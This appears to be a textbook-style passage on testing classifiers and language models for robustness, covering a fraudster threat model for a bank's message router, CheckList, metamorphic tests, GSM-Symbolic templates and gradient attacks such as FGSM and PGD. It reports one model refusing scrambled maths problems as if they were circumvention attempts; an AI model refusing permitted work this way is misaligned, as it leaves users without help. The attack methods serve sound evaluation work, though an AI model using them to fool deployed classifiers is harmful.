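The attacker's goal determines which errors count. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning separates attempts to disrupt a system, make it give wrong outputs, and extract private information. An attacker may want only one kind of wrong output. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where the defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, not harmless programs that are blocked.

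The bank's adversary is a customer who made a payment and now denies it. The bank's threat model could read as follows:

- **Goal:** to have a false fraud report sent to the disputed-payments team, which refunds small sums without an investigation. Sending other messages to the fraud team gains this customer nothing.
- **Knowledge:** which department replies to each message, but not the classifier's internal workings or its confidence.
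- **Capabilities:** to reword the message freely, as long as it still denies the payment, and to send about 20 messages before staff become suspicious.

Researchers disagree about how much to assume an attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues say that evaluators of a defence should assume the attacker knows exactly how it works, because developers can't count on keeping the design secret. A model that withstands such an attacker also withstands one who knows less, but the reverse doesn't hold.

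Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, argue that research often assumes attackers have more access than they do in practice. They surveyed 271 people who work with AI about the access outsiders have to their systems. About a third (32.8%) let outsiders submit inputs and see the outputs, and 25.1% gave outsiders no access. Only 4.1% reported enough access for an attack that requires both the model and the ability to submit inputs, compared with 34.6% for an attack that doesn't require the model itself.

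The number of attempts matters too. Most of the published attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries to a model whose workings the attacker couldn't see. Only 4.8% of survey respondents reported a query limit in that range. Limits below 100 and no limit at all were each about three times as common. The survey excluded people who worked only with services like ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to public chatbots.

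A developer who advertises a defence to others should follow Carlini and colleagues, because the buyers' attackers may know anything. The bank is assessing one classifier behind its own login, so a test based on a realistic attacker will give it a better estimate of its current risk. It should record the assumption next to the result, because the result would no longer apply if someone leaked the model. As *Physical AI* (2026) points out, testers can't directly compare attack success rates when the attackers had different access or different aims.

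### Setting limits on each change

The next step is to write down the perturbation set. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial evaluation, defines it for an item x as:

P(x) = { x′ : d(x, x′) ≤ ε and sem(x′) = sem(x) }

Here x′ is an altered version of x, d measures the distance between the two, ε is the largest distance allowed, and sem stands for meaning. A change is in the set if it is small enough and doesn't alter the meaning.

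For images, a limit on how much each pixel may change often covers both conditions, but text needs a separate check on meaning. Some adversaries have no reason to keep changes small. Carlini and colleagues note that a malware author can alter a program as much as necessary, as long as it still does its damage. The fraudster targeting the bank is in the same position, so for rewordings the bank drops the distance limit and keeps only the condition on meaning.

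Each rule should be precise enough for two testers to apply it the same way. For example, "swap two neighbouring letters in one word" is more precise than "typing errors", which could mean anything from one wrong letter to an unreadable message.

### Working out the expected behaviour with CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for deciding systematically what a language system should do. Testers draw a grid with capabilities as rows and types of test as columns, then consider what test would fit each cell. The suggested capabilities are vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typing errors and irrelevant changes, names, fairness, the order of events, negation, working out whom a pronoun refers to, who did what to whom, and simple logic. Testers add others that matter for their task.

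The three columns differ in what counts as a failure. These examples come from sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is positive, negative or neutral:

- **A minimum functionality test** uses simple examples with known answers to check one behaviour. "I didn't love the food" should come out as negative. A template can produce many such sentences by varying the verb and the noun.
- **An invariance test** changes something that shouldn't matter and expects the same answer. If a tweet asks an airline to fly to Cuba, replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" shouldn't change its sentiment.
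- **A directional expectation test** makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline shouldn't make its sentiment more positive.

The definition of failure may include a tolerance. In the invariance tests, Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only if the predicted label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. In the directional test, they counted a failure only if the sentiment score rose by more than 0.1.

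Part of the completed grid for Google's commercial sentiment system shows why it is useful to separate the columns. The figures are failure rates, and a dash means there is no test.

| Capability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 15.0% | 16.2% | 34.6% |
| Names | 0.0% | 20.8% | – |
| Negation | 76.4% | – | – |

The system passed every simple test involving names, but its answer changed in about a fifth of cases when testers swapped one place name for another.

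Ribeiro and colleagues ran the tests in late 2019 on systems sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Microsoft's and Amazon's systems failed every test in which the negation came at the end, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Google's failed 90.4% of them. Simple typing errors changed between 5.6% and 10.4% of answers. A research model based on BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the sentences containing negation in an ordinary test set, but failed 84.8% of the tests with negation at the end. These rates describe systems from 2019 and can't be used to judge current products.

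In the first of two user studies on whether the method helps testers, the team behind Microsoft's system spent about five hours with the researchers. The team already tested for negation and collected bugs from customers, but it thought of about 30 new tests, ran about 20 of them and found many bugs it hadn't known about.

In the second study, Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people, in three groups of six, two hours to test a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Those who worked unaided wrote 5.8 tests on average and found 2.2 bugs that they rated severe enough to fix. Those given a list of capabilities averaged 10.2 tests and 5.5 bugs. Those given both the list and tools for templates averaged 13.5 tests and 6.2 bugs, with 198 cases per test compared with 5 for the group that had only the list. Most of the gain in bugs therefore came from the list. The groups were small and the participants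 rated their own bugs, although another person who re-rated them reached nearly the same totals.

Ribeiro and colleagues say that CheckList doesn't cover worst-case security. Testers fill in each cell with changes that seem sensible, so an adversary may find a change that nobody thought of.

### Tests that need no labelled answers

Invariance and directional tests, unlike minimum functionality tests, don't need a correct answer for every example. Ribeiro and colleagues adapted them from metamorphic testing, a software engineering technique for programs whose output is hard to check.

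Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, describe a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. Suppose it reports that the shortest route from c to a goes through d and b and has length 34. In a large network, this is hard to confirm. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest route from a to c must also have length 34. The shortest routes from c to b and from b to a must add up to 34 too. If the program gives other lengths, it contains an error, even though the tester still doesn't know the right answer.

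In general, a metamorphic relation has two parts, one about the inputs and one about the outputs. For two messages, x₁ and x₂, and a classifier h:

if R_in(x₁, x₂) is true, then R_out(h(x₁), h(x₂)) should be true

For the bank, R_in might be "x₂ is x₁ with one word replaced by a synonym", and R_out would be h(x₁) = h(x₂). Neither part includes the correct department y, so the bank could run this test on every message in its archive without paying anyone to label them.

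The right relation depends on the form of the output. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" as a pair that should get the same label. This is reasonable if the only labels are positive, neutral and negative. If the system gives a score, "excellent" should probably score higher, and a tester who required equal scores would record a false failure.

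Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, measured what such tests catch and miss. They collected 191 relations from earlier papers and ran 36 of them on three models that are now old, including GPT-4. The models violated the relation in 18% of about 560,000 tests. The researchers checked a sample of the violations by hand and found that 62% were real faults. Many of the rest came from alterations that changed the text too much or too little.

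Cho and colleagues also had correct answers for the original inputs, so they could see what a test without labels would miss. In roughly 11% of tests, the model got the original right but violated the relation, a failure that an accuracy test on the originals would have missed. In about 27%, the original answer was wrong but the relation held, and in about 10%, the original was wrong and the relation failed too. The relations missed nearly three quarters of the wrong original answers (27 out of 37), because a model passes if it makes the same mistake on both versions.

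Researchers now apply such relations well beyond sentiment analysis. Zheng and colleagues reviewed 93 studies and found them applied to invented facts, fairness, computer code, dialogue systems and autonomous agents. Testers also use language models for tasks such as proposing relations and writing the altered inputs. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes a tool that runs the tests automatically and lets users add their own relations. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter presents CheckList's grid as a template for an item bank, a stock of reusable test cases whose difficulty testers have measured on many models.

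### Many kinds of change or a few

A tester with a fixed budget can try many kinds of change a few times each, or a few kinds many times. The Stanford chapter compares two ways to spend 50 hours looking for a model's failures: 50 people each spend an hour trying a wide range of attacks, or five experts each spend ten hours on a single type. The broad plan is more likely to represent everything that could go wrong, while the narrow plan produces harder cases, which can distinguish between two models that both pass the easy ones.

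If the bank tested more kinds of change with the same number of variants, it would be more likely to miss failures for any one kind. Its 800 variants cover four kinds of change, with 200 variants of each. Fraud reports make up 40 of the 200 original items, so each kind of change has 40 fraud variants. With 20 kinds of change, the same 800 variants would include only eight fraud variants of each. Suppose one kind of change makes the classifier misroute 10% of fraud reports. If failures are independent, the bank would see no failures 43% of the time with eight variants (0.9⁸), compared with about 1.5% of the time with 40 variants (0.9⁴⁰).

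If the bank tests fewer kinds of change in more depth, it will learn nothing about the 16 it leaves out. CheckList's second user study shows the problems with too little breadth and too little depth. Participants without the list of capabilities covered 3.2 on average, compared with 7.5 for those who had it, and found fewer bugs. But some participants tested the right capability, such as negation, and still missed the bug because their examples were too similar.

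A sensible compromise is to try a few examples of many kinds of change in a pilot, then test in depth the kinds that cause failures or could do the most harm. The final test should use new messages, since the pilot's failures partly determined which kinds of change it covers.

### Ranking failures and fixing the pass mark

In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) use the example of software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, to show why failures need ranking. Accuracy gives a missed cancer the same weight as a false alarm over a healthy mole. They argue that choosing a measure and a minimum score involves value judgements about which harms to accept.

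Participants in CheckList's user study rated each bug from 1 (not a bug) to 5 (no model with this bug should be in use). A scale like this is more useful if testers agree on it before they see the failures. They should consider how much harm one failure would do and whether someone could cause it again at will.

The bank should also set the pass mark before testing. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose (European Commission, *Article 9*), but it doesn't specify the thresholds. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standard, guideline or court ruling that says what level of accuracy is appropriate, and they doubt that future standards will settle the question. NIST declines to recommend a tolerable level of risk because it depends so heavily on how the system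 is used. The bank therefore has to choose its own thresholds and give its reasons.

### The bank's test specification

If the classifier sends an ordinary message to the wrong department, staff forward it and the customer waits another day. A misrouted fraud report can leave a thief with access to an account, or let a false claim through without an investigation. The bank therefore sets separate pass marks for the 40 fraud reports and the 160 other messages. It makes one of each kind of variant from every original message.

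| Change | Expected result | Severity of a failure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters in one word | Original's correct department | Fraud reports: high. Others: low | Fraud reports: 38 of 40. Others: 128 of 160 |
| Replace one word with a synonym | Original's correct department | Fraud reports: high. Others: low | Fraud reports: 38 of 40. Others: 128 of 160 |
| Reword the whole message, keeping every fact | Original's correct department | Fraud reports: very high. Others: low | Fraud reports: 39 of 40. Others: 128 of 160 |
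| Add a sentence that mentions another department's business but asks for nothing | Original's correct department, not the one mentioned | Fraud reports: very high. Others: low | Fraud reports: 39 of 40. Others: 128 of 160 |

The last two changes have a higher severity for fraud reports because a fraudster can plan them and reuse whatever works. A fraudster needs only one successful change, so the bank also requires the classifier to get the original and all four variants right in at least 36 of the 40 fraud families.

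A variant passes if the classifier sends it to the correct department. Matching the answer for the original message isn't enough, because the classifier misrouted ten of the 200 originals, and a test of agreement alone would pass variants misrouted in the same way. The marks for the other 160 messages keep a classifier from passing by sending everything to the fraud team, which would meet every fraud mark.

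All four changes leave the correct department unchanged. The bank also wants a directional test, in which adding "I don't recognise yesterday's payment" to an ordinary message should send it to the fraud team. The bank keeps these cases in a separate set because a family with two correct departments would make the agreement measure meaningless.

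## Making test cases with templates and fixed edits

A short program can apply fixed rules to make every kind of variant in the bank's test except the full rewording, which needs another method. Rules take little effort to apply, and anyone can rerun them and get the same variants. Their main weakness is that a rule meant to change only how a question is written can also make it harder or change its meaning.

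### From a question to a template

A template is a question with slots in place of some of its words and numbers. Take a simple piece of arithmetic: Maya needs 30 candles and already has 6. Candles come in boxes of 8. How many boxes must she buy? The answer is (30 − 6) / 8 = 3. As a template, the question becomes:

{name} needs {n} {items} and already has {m}. The {items} come in boxes of {k}. How many boxes must {name} buy?

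The tester then works through five steps:

1. List the values each slot may take: some names, some objects that shops sell in boxes, and a range for each number.
2. Write the conditions that make the question sensible. Here n must be larger than m, and k must divide n − m exactly, so that nobody has to buy part of a box.
3. Write a program for the answer, in this case (n − m) / k.
4. Draw values at random, throw away any draw that breaks a condition, and fill the slots with the rest.
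5. Remove duplicates.

Three variants might come out like this:

| Version | n | m | k | Computed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: Maya, candles | 30 | 6 | 8 | 24 / 8 = 3 |
| Omar, plates | 45 | 10 | 7 | 35 / 7 = 5 |
| Lena, cups | 52 | 16 | 9 | 36 / 9 = 4 |
| Ravi, tiles | 943 | 187 | 27 | 756 / 27 = 28 |

All three variants are valid, and all take one subtraction and one division. But Ravi's question involves dividing 756 by 27, so a model may choose the right steps and still get the division wrong.

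Large numbers like Ravi's can get into a test set because narrow ranges allow too few combinations. If the conditions leave only 100 valid combinations of numbers, 50 random draws will produce about 40 different ones. A tester who wants 50 different combinations can keep drawing or widen the ranges, but wider ranges also add harder arithmetic.

The answer program also needs checking, because a mistake there mislabels many variants at once. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that uses templates for olympiad-level mathematics. In one problem, the slots are the three sides of a triangle, and the model must find the length of a segment as a fraction m/n in lowest terms and give m + n. The published program calculates the length as a decimal, then looks for the closest fraction with a denominator below 1,000. This fails for some triangles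 the template allows. With BC = 11, CA = 12 and AB = 3, the exact length is 1573/1043, so the right answer is 2616, which the program can't produce. A model that solved this variant correctly would be marked wrong. Using exact fractions throughout the program would fix the problem.

### Fixed edits to existing questions

A fixed edit applies one rule to a finished question. Most edits are not supposed to change the answer, so the edited question can keep the original's label.

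Typing errors are the simplest case. The bank's program picks a word of at least four letters and swaps two neighbouring letters inside it. It has to skip amounts and account numbers, because a swap there would change the facts. It also has to reject any swap that spells another word, such as "form" becoming "from".

Renaming replaces the names of people, places or products with others of the same kind. *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) compared renaming with another light edit, rewriting numbers in a different format ("5 dollars" for "$5"), on three small open models. Every model lost more correct answers when the number formats changed than when the names did. The reported rates, up to 63%, are hard to reconcile with how often models of this size answer such questions correctly, so the ranking of the two edits is more believable than the rates themselves.

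Reordering moves sentences or answer options, and is safe only when their order carries no information. For example, "My card stopped working. I ordered a new one" describes a different problem if the sentences change places.

An added sentence shouldn't change which team the customer needs, but this is easy to get wrong. For a message about a lost card, the bank's program might add "I also have a mortgage with you." It shouldn't add "My wallet turned up this morning", because the customer might then no longer need the lost-cards team.

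A changed premise is different because it also changes the right answer. If the tester deletes the sentence about boxes of 8 from Maya's question, nobody can tell how many boxes she needs. The model should point this out, and it fails if it still answers 3. Štefánik and colleagues include edits of this kind. On one olympiad problem, Qwen3.5 went from 100% correct over repeated attempts to 10% after an edit left the problem with no solution. They also report that typing errors in one problem lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 60% to 30%. These are selected examples from single problems, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

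### Graded damage to images

With images, a program can control both the kind of edit and its strength. The standard example is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. They applied 15 kinds of damage, including noise, motion blur, fog and heavy compression, to ImageNet's validation photographs at five levels of severity. Each damaged photograph kept its original label, on the assumption that people could still recognise the object. D'Amour and colleagues took from this collection the pixelated photographs on which their identically trained models differed so much.

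Some kinds of damage are harder than others for every model. To keep these from dominating the total, Hendrycks and Dietterich divided a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012:

corruption error = (model's error rates, summed over the five levels) / (AlexNet's error rates, summed over the same levels)

They then averaged the result over the 15 kinds of damage. A model with half of AlexNet's errors on fog scores 50% for fog.

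ImageNet-C is mostly of historical interest now. Its rules are public, so a developer can apply the same damage to training images, and a good score may come from training on those 15 effects. Taori and colleagues also found that robustness to artificial damage is a poor predictor of robustness to new photographs. Grading the damage by severity is still useful, including for text. If the bank put one, two and then three typing errors into each message, it could see whether the classifier declines gradually or fails suddenly.

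### GSM-Symbolic

GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, is so popular that its questions have probably leaked into training data, raising the worry that language models have memorised them. In *GSM-Symbolic*, the best-known template-based test of language models, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates and generated 50 variants of each, with new names and numbers. They checked automatically that the original values met each template's conditions and gave the original answer. They also read ten variants from every template and reviewed any question that fewer than two models got right.

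The 5,000 variants formed 50 test sets, each with one version of all 100 questions, and 25 models were tested on them. A model's score could vary from set to set, by more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Most models also had lower average scores on the variants than on the original questions. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88% to 82.1%, although GPT-4o barely changed, from 95% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers in a question lowered scores more than changing the names.

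Mirzadeh and colleagues also added to some questions to make them harder. In a question about the price of a phone call, for example, they added a second price cut, and then a discount for large bills. With two such additions per question, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 41.8% for the instruction-tuned Gemma2-9B, but rose slightly from 92.7% to 94% for o1-preview, the strongest model in the study on these questions.

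The largest drops came from GSM-NoOp, which added a sentence to each question that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The correct total is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. GPT-4o scored 63.1% on this set, o1-preview 77.4% and Phi-3-mini 18%.

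Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that current language models don't reason formally. They hypothesized that models "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data". If so, a model should do worse when a question differs from the version it learned, even if the logic is the same.

### Were the variants harder than the originals?

That argument holds only if the variants are as difficult as the original questions. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an early critique on ICLR Blogposts, examines the GSM-Symbolic paper's example template, which is about a child's toys. The original question had 62 toys, including 14 bouncy balls. The template drew the total from 100 to 500 and the bouncy balls from 85 to 200, so it could never have generated the original. The critique used separate tests of addition to estimate how these ranges would affect accuracy.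 Phi-3.5-mini would get all the sums in the question right 82.1% of the time with the published ranges, and 86.6% of the time with ranges close to the original values. That 4.5-point difference on one template is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, the difference was under one point.

Mirzadeh and colleagues say they widened the number ranges slightly to get enough variants, because conditions such as whole-number answers rule out many values. They thought the wider ranges were harmless because the two models they checked could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly.

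The critique also tested whether the drops were larger than chance would explain. Of the 25 models, tested separately, three did significantly worse on the variants and one did significantly better. Two of those four results are doubtful, the drop for Gemma-7b and the gain for Llama 3 8B. In the published table, Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version scored 50% and 33% on the originals, but both scored 25.6% on the variants. The two versions of Llama 3 8B also share a variant score. These matches suggest a copying error.

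Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models instead of relying on the table. Their analysis allows for some questions being harder than others in every version. Only eight models showed a significant change, and that is by a lenient standard, because the analysis doesn't correct for running 20 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about one test would be significant by chance even if no model had really changed.

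They also confirmed that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals. To measure the effect, they gave each question a number load:

number load = sum of log₁₀(n) over the whole numbers n in the question

The logarithm goes up by one each time a number becomes ten times larger, so the load roughly follows the number of digits. The load is 3.2 for Maya's question, 3.5 for Omar's, 3.9 for Lena's and 6.7 for Ravi's. When Długosz and colleagues accounted for number load, the difference between originals and variants was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

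Długosz and colleagues then changed the prompt to find out why the eight models did worse. For Phi-2, the difference persisted when the worked examples in the prompt were in ordinary language but vanished when the model wrote a program and a computer did the calculations, which suggests that its problem was arithmetic. Gemma-2b improved when the prompt made it list the known quantities before solving, so it may have been losing track of what each number referred to. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, they found no better explanation than the one Mirzadeh and colleagues had offered, that the models were repeating patterns from training.

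The other 12 models may also have been affected. Each answered only 100 original questions, so a real drop of several points could easily fail to reach significance. The re-evaluation still undermines the broad claim about language models, since the drop was neither universal nor due to a single cause. All of these models are now old, and the 20 that Długosz and colleagues tested have fewer than 30 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

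A more recent model did much better. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs of originals and variants. The model got 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the variants right. GSM-Symbolic was public before the model's training data ended, so that data may include some of the variants too.

Kutakh also found a question that the model got wrong every time. Pat has a flower bed 111 feet long. Her flowers grow 12 inches wide, she needs to leave 1.5 feet between plants, she already owns 17, and new ones cost $6 each. The model kept answering about $162, which is the cost if each plant takes up 2.5 feet, its own width plus the gap. The labelled answer is $342, which is right only if each plant takes up 1.5 feet and its width doesn't count. Kutakh mainly attributes the result to the model misunderstanding the question, but suggests trying it on people.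 The wording seems the more likely cause. A doubtful label like this affects one item in an ordinary test set, but a template can repeat it in all 50 variants.

A template should therefore hold difficulty constant unless the tester wants to study difficulty. For Maya's question, this could mean keeping n to two digits and k to one digit, which excludes Ravi's version. The ranges should include the original values so that the template can reproduce the question it came from. A tester can also give the model the bare calculations, such as 756 / 27, as a separate test. If the model fails those as often as the full questions, the wording isn't causing the failures.

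### When an irrelevant sentence isn't irrelevant

The critics of GSM-Symbolic did not dispute the drops on GSM-NoOp, which were significant for every model. A forum post, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), argues instead that many of the added sentences may not have been irrelevant. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, hadn't released GSM-NoOp, so the post describes a new set. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an extra sentence for each of 945 questions, with instructions to keep it irrelevant. These sentences lowered scores about as much as in the original study.

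GPT-5.5 then rejected every sentence that it judged could reasonably affect the answer, leaving only 117 of the 945. It passed "4 of the boys are siblings of some of the girls" in a question about the number of children. It rejected "though last month they were on sale for €12 each" because a reader given two prices might wonder which to use. On the 117 questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between zero and two points, too little to distinguish from chance.

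This evidence is limited because language models both wrote and judged the sentences, and when Claude Opus judged the same set, it kept 36% instead of 12%. GPT-5.5 may also have passed mostly the easy cases, since a sentence that causes one model to make a mistake is also likely to look relevant to another. Ambiguity doesn't excuse every failure in the original study either, because a kiwi still counts as a kiwi when it is small. But the result fits readers' common assumption that a question mentions a detail for a reason. The bank has the same problem with its added sentences, so its reviewers should reject any that could reasonably change which department a message should go to.

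### Scrambled text and a misleading average

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, tried to keep problems equally difficult by leaving the mathematics unchanged. They applied 13 edits to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a demanding American school competition. Some edits are mild, such as putting "not not" in front of numbers and adjectives. Others scramble the text by reversing the letters of each word, alternating the words of two different problems, or writing the problem back and forth across a grid. The prompt explains how to undo the scrambling, and a script can recover the original text exactly.

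The average loss of accuracy varied widely among the eight models. It was 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B, two open models. Claude Opus 4.6 was the outlier, losing 52% even though it was among the strongest models in the group.

Golikov and colleagues examined Claude Opus 4.6's responses and found that it had mostly refused to answer, particularly when a prompt involved manipulating symbols. They suspect that safety training led it to treat scrambled text as an attempt to get around its restrictions. A refusal still fails a user who wanted the problem solved, but it isn't evidence about the model's mathematical ability, and a developer would fix it differently. A tester who reported only the average would have put Claude Opus 4.6 next to a seven-billion-parameter model and implied that they shared a weakness.

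Even without refusals, the drops in accuracy don't measure mathematical reasoning alone, because a model has to unscramble a problem before it can solve it. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, and 65% when it ran up and down the columns. The mathematics was identical, so the extra errors must come from reading the grid or from the effort it took. Length limits add to the difficulty. Golikov and colleagues allowed about 32,000 tokens (pieces of text) per answer and marked an answer wrong if it reached the limit before finishing. On one edit, Nemotron-7B used 27,000 tokens on average and got nothing right. Asking a model only to recover the original text would show how much of its drop in accuracy comes from decoding.

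### Replacing the right answer in a medical exam

Edits to multiple-choice questions can be even simpler. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A model that works out the right treatment should choose the new option, because that treatment is no longer listed, but a model that relies on familiar pairs of questions and answers might choose a wrong treatment.

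The edit is mechanical, but it doesn't always produce a valid question, because one of the remaining options may be defensible once the best one has gone. A clinician checked every altered question, and 68 of the 100 made it into the test. All six models did worse on them:

| Model | Correct with original options (of 68) | Correct with "None of the other answers" (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 |
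| o3-mini | 65 | 54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 |

Scores fell least for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length before answering. Gemini 2.0 Flash matched DeepSeek-R1 on the original questions but answered 17 fewer of the altered ones correctly.

Bedi and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that the clinical reasoning stays the same, so a drop suggests pattern matching. A model can answer the original question by recognising the best option, but to answer the altered one it must rule out every remaining option. That is harder for people too, and the study has no human scores for comparison. Some models may also avoid "none of the other answers" because it is seldom correct in exams. A useful control would replace a wrong option with the same phrase and leave the right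 one in. If a model still did well, the phrase itself would not be the problem. Newer models have since overtaken all six that were tested, so the counts are better evidence about the method than about medical AI today.

### What rules can't reach

Like a CheckList test, a rule covers only what its writer thought of, and generating thousands of variants doesn't fix an omission. Templates also produce repetitive tests: the 5,000 variants in GSM-Symbolic contain 100 stories, so a model that has trouble with one story's wording may fail most of that story's 50 versions. Because of this repetition, a model trained on a template can learn the template instead of the skill, as BERT partly did with HANS.

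Templates and fixed edits work best when a program can compute the right answer or an edit clearly doesn't change it, as in arithmetic and message routing. They are less suited to summarizing a complaint or replying to an upset customer, because no formula gives the right output. A list of synonyms also can't turn "Someone has used my card" into "There's a payment to a garage in Leeds, and I've never been to Leeds", because the two fraud reports share few words.

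The rules described here also don't use the model's responses. Suppose a message has 120 possible synonym swaps, two of which would send it to the wrong department. The bank's program makes one swap at random, so it has less than a 2% chance of finding either. But the fraudster in the bank's threat model can choose each new wording after seeing where the last one went.

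## Making test cases by searching for a model's failures

A tester can search for failures the way the fraudster does, by trying a change, seeing how the classifier responds, and using the response to choose the next change. Because the search adapts its variants to one model, it finds failures much faster than fixed rules, which give every model the same kinds of variant. But its results are harder to interpret, because a weak search can find nothing even when the model has failures.

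### Maximising the loss

A search learns little if all it knows is whether each answer was right or wrong. Suppose a change lowers the classifier's probability for the correct department from 97% to 80%. The answer is still right, but the change has moved it closer to a mistake. Most search programs therefore use a graded loss, such as −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. Here the loss rises from 0.03 to 0.22. The task is then to find the allowed change that makes the loss as large as possible:

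find the δ in S that maximises L(x + δ, y)

Here x is the original item, y its correct answer, δ the change and S the perturbation set. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that earlier attack methods were all attempts to solve this one problem.

For an image, δ is a list of changes to the pixel values, and S usually allows each value to move by at most ε in either direction. If the tester has access to the inside of the network, a standard calculation gives the gradient, ∇ₓL, which shows how quickly the loss would rise as each pixel became brighter. The fast method that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced uses only the sign of each entry:

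x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Every pixel moves by the full ε, up where brightening raises the loss and down where it lowers it.

### How small changes add up

A linear classifier shows why this works. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and compares the score with a threshold. In this example, the classifier has 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and an item scores 0.8 above the threshold. The tester may change each input by at most 0.1.

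Lowering a positively weighted input by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and so does raising a negatively weighted input by 0.1. Doing this to all 100 inputs lowers the score by 1.0, which puts the item 0.2 below the threshold, and the classifier gets it wrong.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down, the score typically moves by about 0.01 × √100 = 0.1, so overturning a margin of 0.8 would take a shift eight times the typical size. In general, with n inputs and weights of average size m, the chosen changes shift the score by εmn, but random ones shift it by only about εm√n. The difference grows with the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, chosen changes of just 0.001 each shift the score by 1.0.

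Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model that classified handwritten 3s and 7s with a 1.6% error rate. Changing each pixel by up to a quarter of its range raised the error rate to 99%. For a linear model with two classes, no other change within that limit raises the error rate more, so one step is enough.

They argued that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave almost linearly around any input. Later measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradict this. The networks' output changed slope more often along the direction chosen by the one-step method than along random directions. The one-step method still makes real networks misclassify many images, but the gradient at the original image can differ from the gradient at the end of the step.

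### Repeating the step

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π (the projection) moves any input outside the perturbation set back to the nearest point in it. For example, if a pixel starts at 100 and the limit is 8, a step that would take it to 109 stops at 108. The search usually starts from a random point within the limits, and the tester can restart it from other points and keep the worst result.

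Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) to train a CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks, then tested it with increasingly strong searches for failures. They also tested it with image changes computed using other networks.

| How the testers chose the changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No changes | 87.3% |
| One step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
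| PGD, 7 steps, on a copy trained only on ordinary images | 86.0% |

The network and the limit on changes are the same in every row, so the 10-point drop from one step to 20 comes entirely from better searching. More searching may eventually stop helping. When Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images, the final losses for each image were similar. They conjectured that no other method that uses only gradients would do much better.

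### Searching without gradients

A tester often can't see inside a model, particularly one that another company runs. If the model returns probabilities, the tester can estimate the gradient by changing the inputs slightly and measuring how the probabilities change, or can try random changes and keep those that raise the loss. If the model returns only its answer, the search can start from an input that the model already gets wrong and move it gradually towards the original input, making sure the model still gets it wrong. Carlini and colleagues note that this approach can find changes as small as those found by the best gradient methods, but with many more queries.

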